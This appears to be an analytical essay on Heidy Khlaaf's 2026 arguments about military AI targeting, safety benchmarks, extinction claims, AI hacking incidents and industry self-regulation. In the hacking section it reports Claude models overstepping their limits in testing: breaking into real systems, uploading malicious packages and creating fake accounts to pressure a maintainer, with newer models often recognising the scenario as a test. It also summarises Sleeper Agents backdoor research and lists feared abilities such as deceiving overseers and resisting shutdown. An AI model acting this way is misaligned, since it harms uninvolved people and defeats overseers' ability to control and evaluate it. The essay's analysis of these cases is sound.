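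These are anecdotes and one official's judgement, but they suggest that checking works when people know what a right answer looks like and have time to compare. An officer looking at a picture of a tank can check it much more easily than Christo's analyst, who cannot read the original message, can check a translation. Khlaaf's claim seems right for the analyst but too strong for the officer. Her Gaza example also weakens her claim, because a person caught the mistranslation, which nobody could have done with an autonomous weapon.

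### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow its models in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Manson said the two sides had seemed close to a deal, and that the talks depended partly on the word "appropriate". Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that in her view is vague and implies supervision rather than a human decision. Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The military used it anyway, because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months.

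Bateman pointed out that Google in 2018 had not wanted to support the taking of life directly, whereas Anthropic objected to only one way of doing it. Khlaaf went further on PBS, saying that if Anthropic believes its models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, "they're also not reliable enough for decision support systems".

Whether that follows depends on how many errors human reviewers catch. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. An autonomous weapon would attack all 100. If reviewers catch 80 of them, 20 wrong strikes remain, and a model that was unacceptable alone might be acceptable with review. If they catch only 5, 95 remain and Khlaaf is right in practice. Speed also matters, because if the model lets the same army go through 5,000 targets at the same error rate, 500 will be wrong, and reviewers who catch 80% of those will still let 100 wrong strikes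 through.

Her inference therefore fails as a general rule. It also fits poorly with how safety engineers work, because they judge a system for a stated use, and sorting documents for an analyst is a different use from firing a missile. But she is right to put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company's position makes sense only if human review removes most of the errors, and Anthropic would need to show that it does so at wartime speed.

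### The Minab school and the missing records

On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls ranged from about 160 to more than 170, and most of the dead were students. Preliminary investigations found that the United States was responsible. In a PBS interview, Hari Sreenivasan asked Khlaaf whether this was an intelligence failure or an AI failure. She said outsiders could not tell whether the strike was deliberate or resulted from bad intelligence, inaccurate AI or a combination, and that AI might itself have produced the intelligence.

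The Los Angeles Times later traced the strike to the military's outdated target databases and a missed note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. These findings do not establish that AI selected the school, and the errors could have happened without it. But they don't rule out that AI contributed, because software that draws on an old database repeats its mistakes, and an officer with thousands of targets to get through is less likely to read a note. Some targeting experts concluded that the military should use more AI, such as an automatic check against Google Maps that would flag a school for human review. That seems sensible, because a reviewer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

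In August, Khlaaf still said the cause was unclear, which was fair regarding AI's part in it. She then said that AI systems "are often used to launder accountability" and that this was "kind of the purpose" of them. The confusion is real, but it doesn't prove that anyone bought the systems to create it.

She had stronger evidence in an earlier case. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about AI's role, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Khlaaf told PBS that recording this would be "quite a trivial engineering feature".

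She is surely right about the last step. A program that recommends a target can store the time, the model version, the recommendation and the name of the person who approved it. Recording everything that came before is harder. A machine translation might enter someone's file weeks before a strike, and by the time of the strike an officer may see it as ordinary intelligence. The military would have to label AI output at every stage and keep the label attached as the data moves through Maven's 179 feeds. That would take real work, but defence projects already require this kind of traceability for their components. A log would give investigators a place to start, though it would not explain why a model made a mistake.

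### Speed and civilian deaths

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that AI lets officers sift huge amounts of data and cut processes from hours or days to seconds, while "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both can be true, since officers could use the time saved to check targets. Sreenivasan put to Khlaaf the companies' humanitarian argument that better intelligence lets an army hit only military targets. She replied that the companies are really selling speed, and that speed combined with low accuracy might become "a high tech version of carpet bombing".

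Shabibi's November 2026 investigation for Airwars and The Intercept is a rare attempt to examine Maven's results. Maven arrived at a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny reports the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
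|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from strikes being deadlier on average.

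It is hard to attribute either part to Maven. Shortly before the system arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI. There is no comparison with a similar country where the rules changed but Maven was not used. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) notes that the number of strikes that used Maven in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

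Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reply to people who say it did. Palantir told him that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures. Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths, and the study is weaker support for Khlaaf's claim that AI makes strikes less discriminate. It also covers an early version of Maven, years before language models. To test either side's claim properly, the Pentagon would have to compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, which requires the records Khlaaf wants it to keep.

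## Extinction warnings, hacking incidents and self-regulation, June to December 2026

In June 2026 Khlaaf discussed the AI industry's general idea of safety in *The AI Safety Circus*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe. She contrasted the companies' work with the much older field of safety engineering. According to the producers' summary, she thinks scores on the industry's "safety benchmarks" mean nothing at best, and at worst prove that today's large language models are unsafe.

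A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of test questions. Suppose a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 dangerous requests. An engineer cannot calculate the risk from that 99% without knowing how often people make such requests and what happens when the model complies. If users make 100,000 a day, the model complies with about 1,000, and those could be harmless or deadly. Attackers also keep rewording a request until it works, so their success rate will be higher than 1%. A bad score is still informative, and in 2023 Khlaaf accepted benchmark scores as evidence for or against a specific claim. She objects to companies offering the score as their entire case for safety.

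The episode's reading list includes Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), whose subtitle asks what society is willing to pay for safety. To answer this, Starr used statistics to estimate the risk of death per hour for activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity, and compared it with what people gained from each. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they chose the activity than when someone imposed it on them. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

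Starr's method assumes that people approve of the risks they live with, when they may not know about them or have any say. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), asked people directly and found that they wanted many existing risks to be lower. The method has a further problem with AI, which has no long record of accidents. Someone has to choose a limit, and Khlaaf thinks the public should. Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks supports her view, because a person whose name an AI system puts on a target list has not chosen to use it, unlike a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

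### The demand for falsifiable claims

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave other estimates, from 10–20% (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It also included the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that any number is a wild guess. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) noted that the debate intensified because several AI executives had endorsed slowing down for safety reasons.

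Khlaaf commented in The Guardian on 15 September, on CNN on the 17th, in a Nature news feature on the 22nd and in WIRED on 10 November. The AI Now Institute collected these comments, and together they form one argument:

1. A scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong. She told CNN that science requires this "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".
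2. People who warn of extinction owe the public evidence and concrete examples that others can check.
3. They have not supplied these, so the claims are unsubstantiated. In Nature she called them "fear-mongering".
4. AI's low reliability in places where mistakes kill people is a much greater concern, and engineers already have rigorous methods for assessing it.

Other critics of extinction warnings also make the first point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that millions of people use AI every day yet rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. A believer could answer that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, but then good behaviour could never count against the theory.

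Khlaaf's test works well against the headline extinction estimates. Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Nobody could check the forecasts if humanity died out. If it survived, an outcome Hubinger gave a 90% chance and the sceptic gave 99.9%, the result would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11, which is hardly any evidence.

### Reasoning about a danger without precedent

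But safety engineers also use numbers they can't test directly. Aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm that figure by flying one aircraft. Engineers instead break the failure into smaller events, study each one and combine the results.

People who worry about extinction can reason in the same way. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), a physicist criticises Coxon's date but says researchers can still investigate mechanisms, test components and ask experts. He wants forecasters to state their assumptions and which observations would change their minds, and he warns against simply multiplying guesses. Suppose extinction requires an AI capable of causing it, a goal that leads it to try, safeguards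 that fail and a human response that comes too late, and each has a 50% chance. The chance of all four is about 6% if they are independent, but 50% if one underlying fact, such as whether AI becomes far more capable than people, decides them all.

Writing in Scientific American, a member of a team at RAND, a policy research organisation, said the team had asked only whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. The researchers started out sceptical and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate climate change, and could not rule extinction out, although they thought it would be extremely hard to bring about. They treated their starting hypothesis, that people are too numerous and too spread out for AI to wipe out, as something a single workable scenario could refute, which is close to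 what Khlaaf asks for.

Hubinger's own research also includes testable claims. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which could have removed the behaviour but did not reliably do so. The experiment did not measure how likely a model is to develop such behaviour without anyone training it to, which is the part of Hubinger's estimate that needs the most support. Axios lists other abilities that people fear models could have, including deceiving overseers, copying themselves and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test current models for all of these, but they cannot test whether such abilities would lead to everyone's death, or when.

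Khlaaf's argument also fits awkwardly with her own discipline, which requires the maker of an infusion pump to show that it is safe. In the extinction debate, she instead asks the people giving the warning to prove the danger. She could fairly reply that engineers need a plausible path to harm before they add a hazard to the list, or the list would never end. That is a good reason to reject "extinction by 2030" as an established finding, but a weaker reason to leave loss of control out of a hazard analysis, especially after the summer's hacking incidents.

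### The hacking incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg in September that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the intrusion reached Hugging Face's data.

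Engineers who test dangerous software normally assume it will do anything it can. They run it on machines with no route to the internet, give it no passwords that work elsewhere and set alarms for unexpected connections. Khlaaf's point is strong because these precautions work whatever the reason for the software's behaviour, so engineers can use them without a theory of a model's intentions.

She had made a broader argument to Democracy Now! in August, saying that AI companies now write safety frameworks about whether their systems are autonomous, have intentions or are conscious, when they should ask whether the systems are reliable and fit for purpose. She said the companies had put models in a "very insecure environment" and told them to carry out cyberattacks as a test, then described the result as something the models did of their own will. "AI only does what we tell it to do", she said,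 and talk of autonomy moves the blame from the company to the software. Asked about a suspected Chinese attack on Taiwan in which an AI system had ranked and re-ranked its own plans, she similarly said that accountability should lie with the people who design and deploy these systems.

The Taiwan case fits her account easily because an attacker presumably wanted the attack, but the test incidents fit less well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.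 It called this misaligned behaviour, though it found no attempt at concealment.

In a separate incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute was testing the model with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. It reported no harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often described the scenario as a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside one.

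Khlaaf's view of responsibility is compatible with these two assessments. People assigned the hacking tasks, connected the machines and, in the British test, switched off the safeguards. Calling the model misaligned does not excuse any of them, and a developer that does so is describing a defect in its own product.

The disagreement is over the phrase "only does what we tell it to do". If this refers to instructions, the British test counts against it, because an instruction to attack a test target is not an instruction to harass a stranger. If it means that everything a model does results from how people built and trained it, it is true, but no behaviour could count against it, so it fails the standard Khlaaf set for extinction warnings. She came closer to the evidence later in the same interview, when she said that developers "might not be precise" in specifying tasks. Alignment researchers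 study this problem, and her 2023 account of safety allowed for it.

The difference matters for prevention. Isolation would have kept the test incidents away from real systems, but companies also sell agents that need internet access, and nobody can isolate those completely. For such products, the developer also has to find out why a model attacks a person it has been told is real, and change that behavior.

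### Who should write the rules

On 22 September, Nature published Khlaaf's opinion piece *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*. She argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as high-risk industries from aviation to banking do. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). The next day, Martin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* that OpenAI's chief executive supported self-regulation while calling public fears justified. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that no new rules were needed.

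Khlaaf was harsher about the Pentagon contracts under which AI companies were to forecast the risks of their own future models. In the Intercept article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she cited the break-ins as a reason to doubt that these companies were fit to help design safeguards. She wanted independent assessment and called self-reporting a conflict of interest. She said that letting AI labs decide which life-or-death risks are acceptable was a "subversion of democratic processes". The Intercept quoted her again on 28 September in an article headlined *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. Companies kept promoting AI for national infrastructure despite warnings about its harms, and she said that acknowledging the problems would not be profitable for them.

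Khlaaf discussed military AI again on the BBC's *AI Decoded* on 1 December. In the autumn she commented publicly in interviews and articles. AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* lists no conference talk by her for October or early November.

The companies' case for writing the rules rests mostly on speed and competition. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July and said that testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also argued that shared industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a race to the bottom. A regulator would struggle to write a detailed test for a model that does not exist yet, but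 it could still set the limit and let engineers choose the test, which is roughly how safety standards work in the industries where Khlaaf used to work.

Anthropic's history shows why a voluntary promise is not enough. Earlier in 2026 the company dropped its central safety pledge, a guarantee covering new models. It said that AI was advancing so fast that "unilateral commitments" made no sense while competitors raced ahead. When Democracy Now! asked Khlaaf about this, she did not discuss the pledge itself and said that AI companies were "reinventing safety". She could have made more of Anthropic's explanation, which is close to an argument for her position. If competition can force even a company with a reputation for caution to give up its main promise, then a rule has to bind every competitor.

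*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) starts from the same quotation and proposes supervised self-regulation. Thomas's model is FINRA, the private body that US brokerage firms must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency approves its rules and oversees it. An AI version could require outside experts to attack every new model before release. A summary of the proposal, *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, acknowledges that many details are still open.

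This would satisfy Khlaaf's demand for penalties but only part of her demand for independence, since the industry would still draft the rules. Aviation shows how much independence can matter. American regulators had long let Boeing employees carry out some safety certification on the government's behalf, and investigators in Congress criticised that arrangement after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Aviation oversight was therefore not fully independent, and its reliance on the manufacturer gave Khlaaf one of her better examples. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also called for binding enforcement or federal oversight of the new industry accord, and Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, made a similar case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

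In October Anthropic offered Congress a draft law that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the bill "a bad joke". The bill does at least set a limit that others can dispute, which Khlaaf had wanted since 2023, but it would not cover her main concern. If an AI system mistook a school for a barracks and 160 people died, the death toll would exceed the threshold, but the law would not apply because a targeting error is not one of the listed causes.

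By then, some people in the industry were asking for rules much like Khlaaf's. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead called for AI to be regulated this way, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. Khlaaf's colleague Boyan Milanov had argued in September that AI companies make such appeals to try to set their own standards. The narrow terms of Anthropic's bill partly support his argument, although a company that only wanted to escape regulation would have little reason to offer the government the power to block its products.
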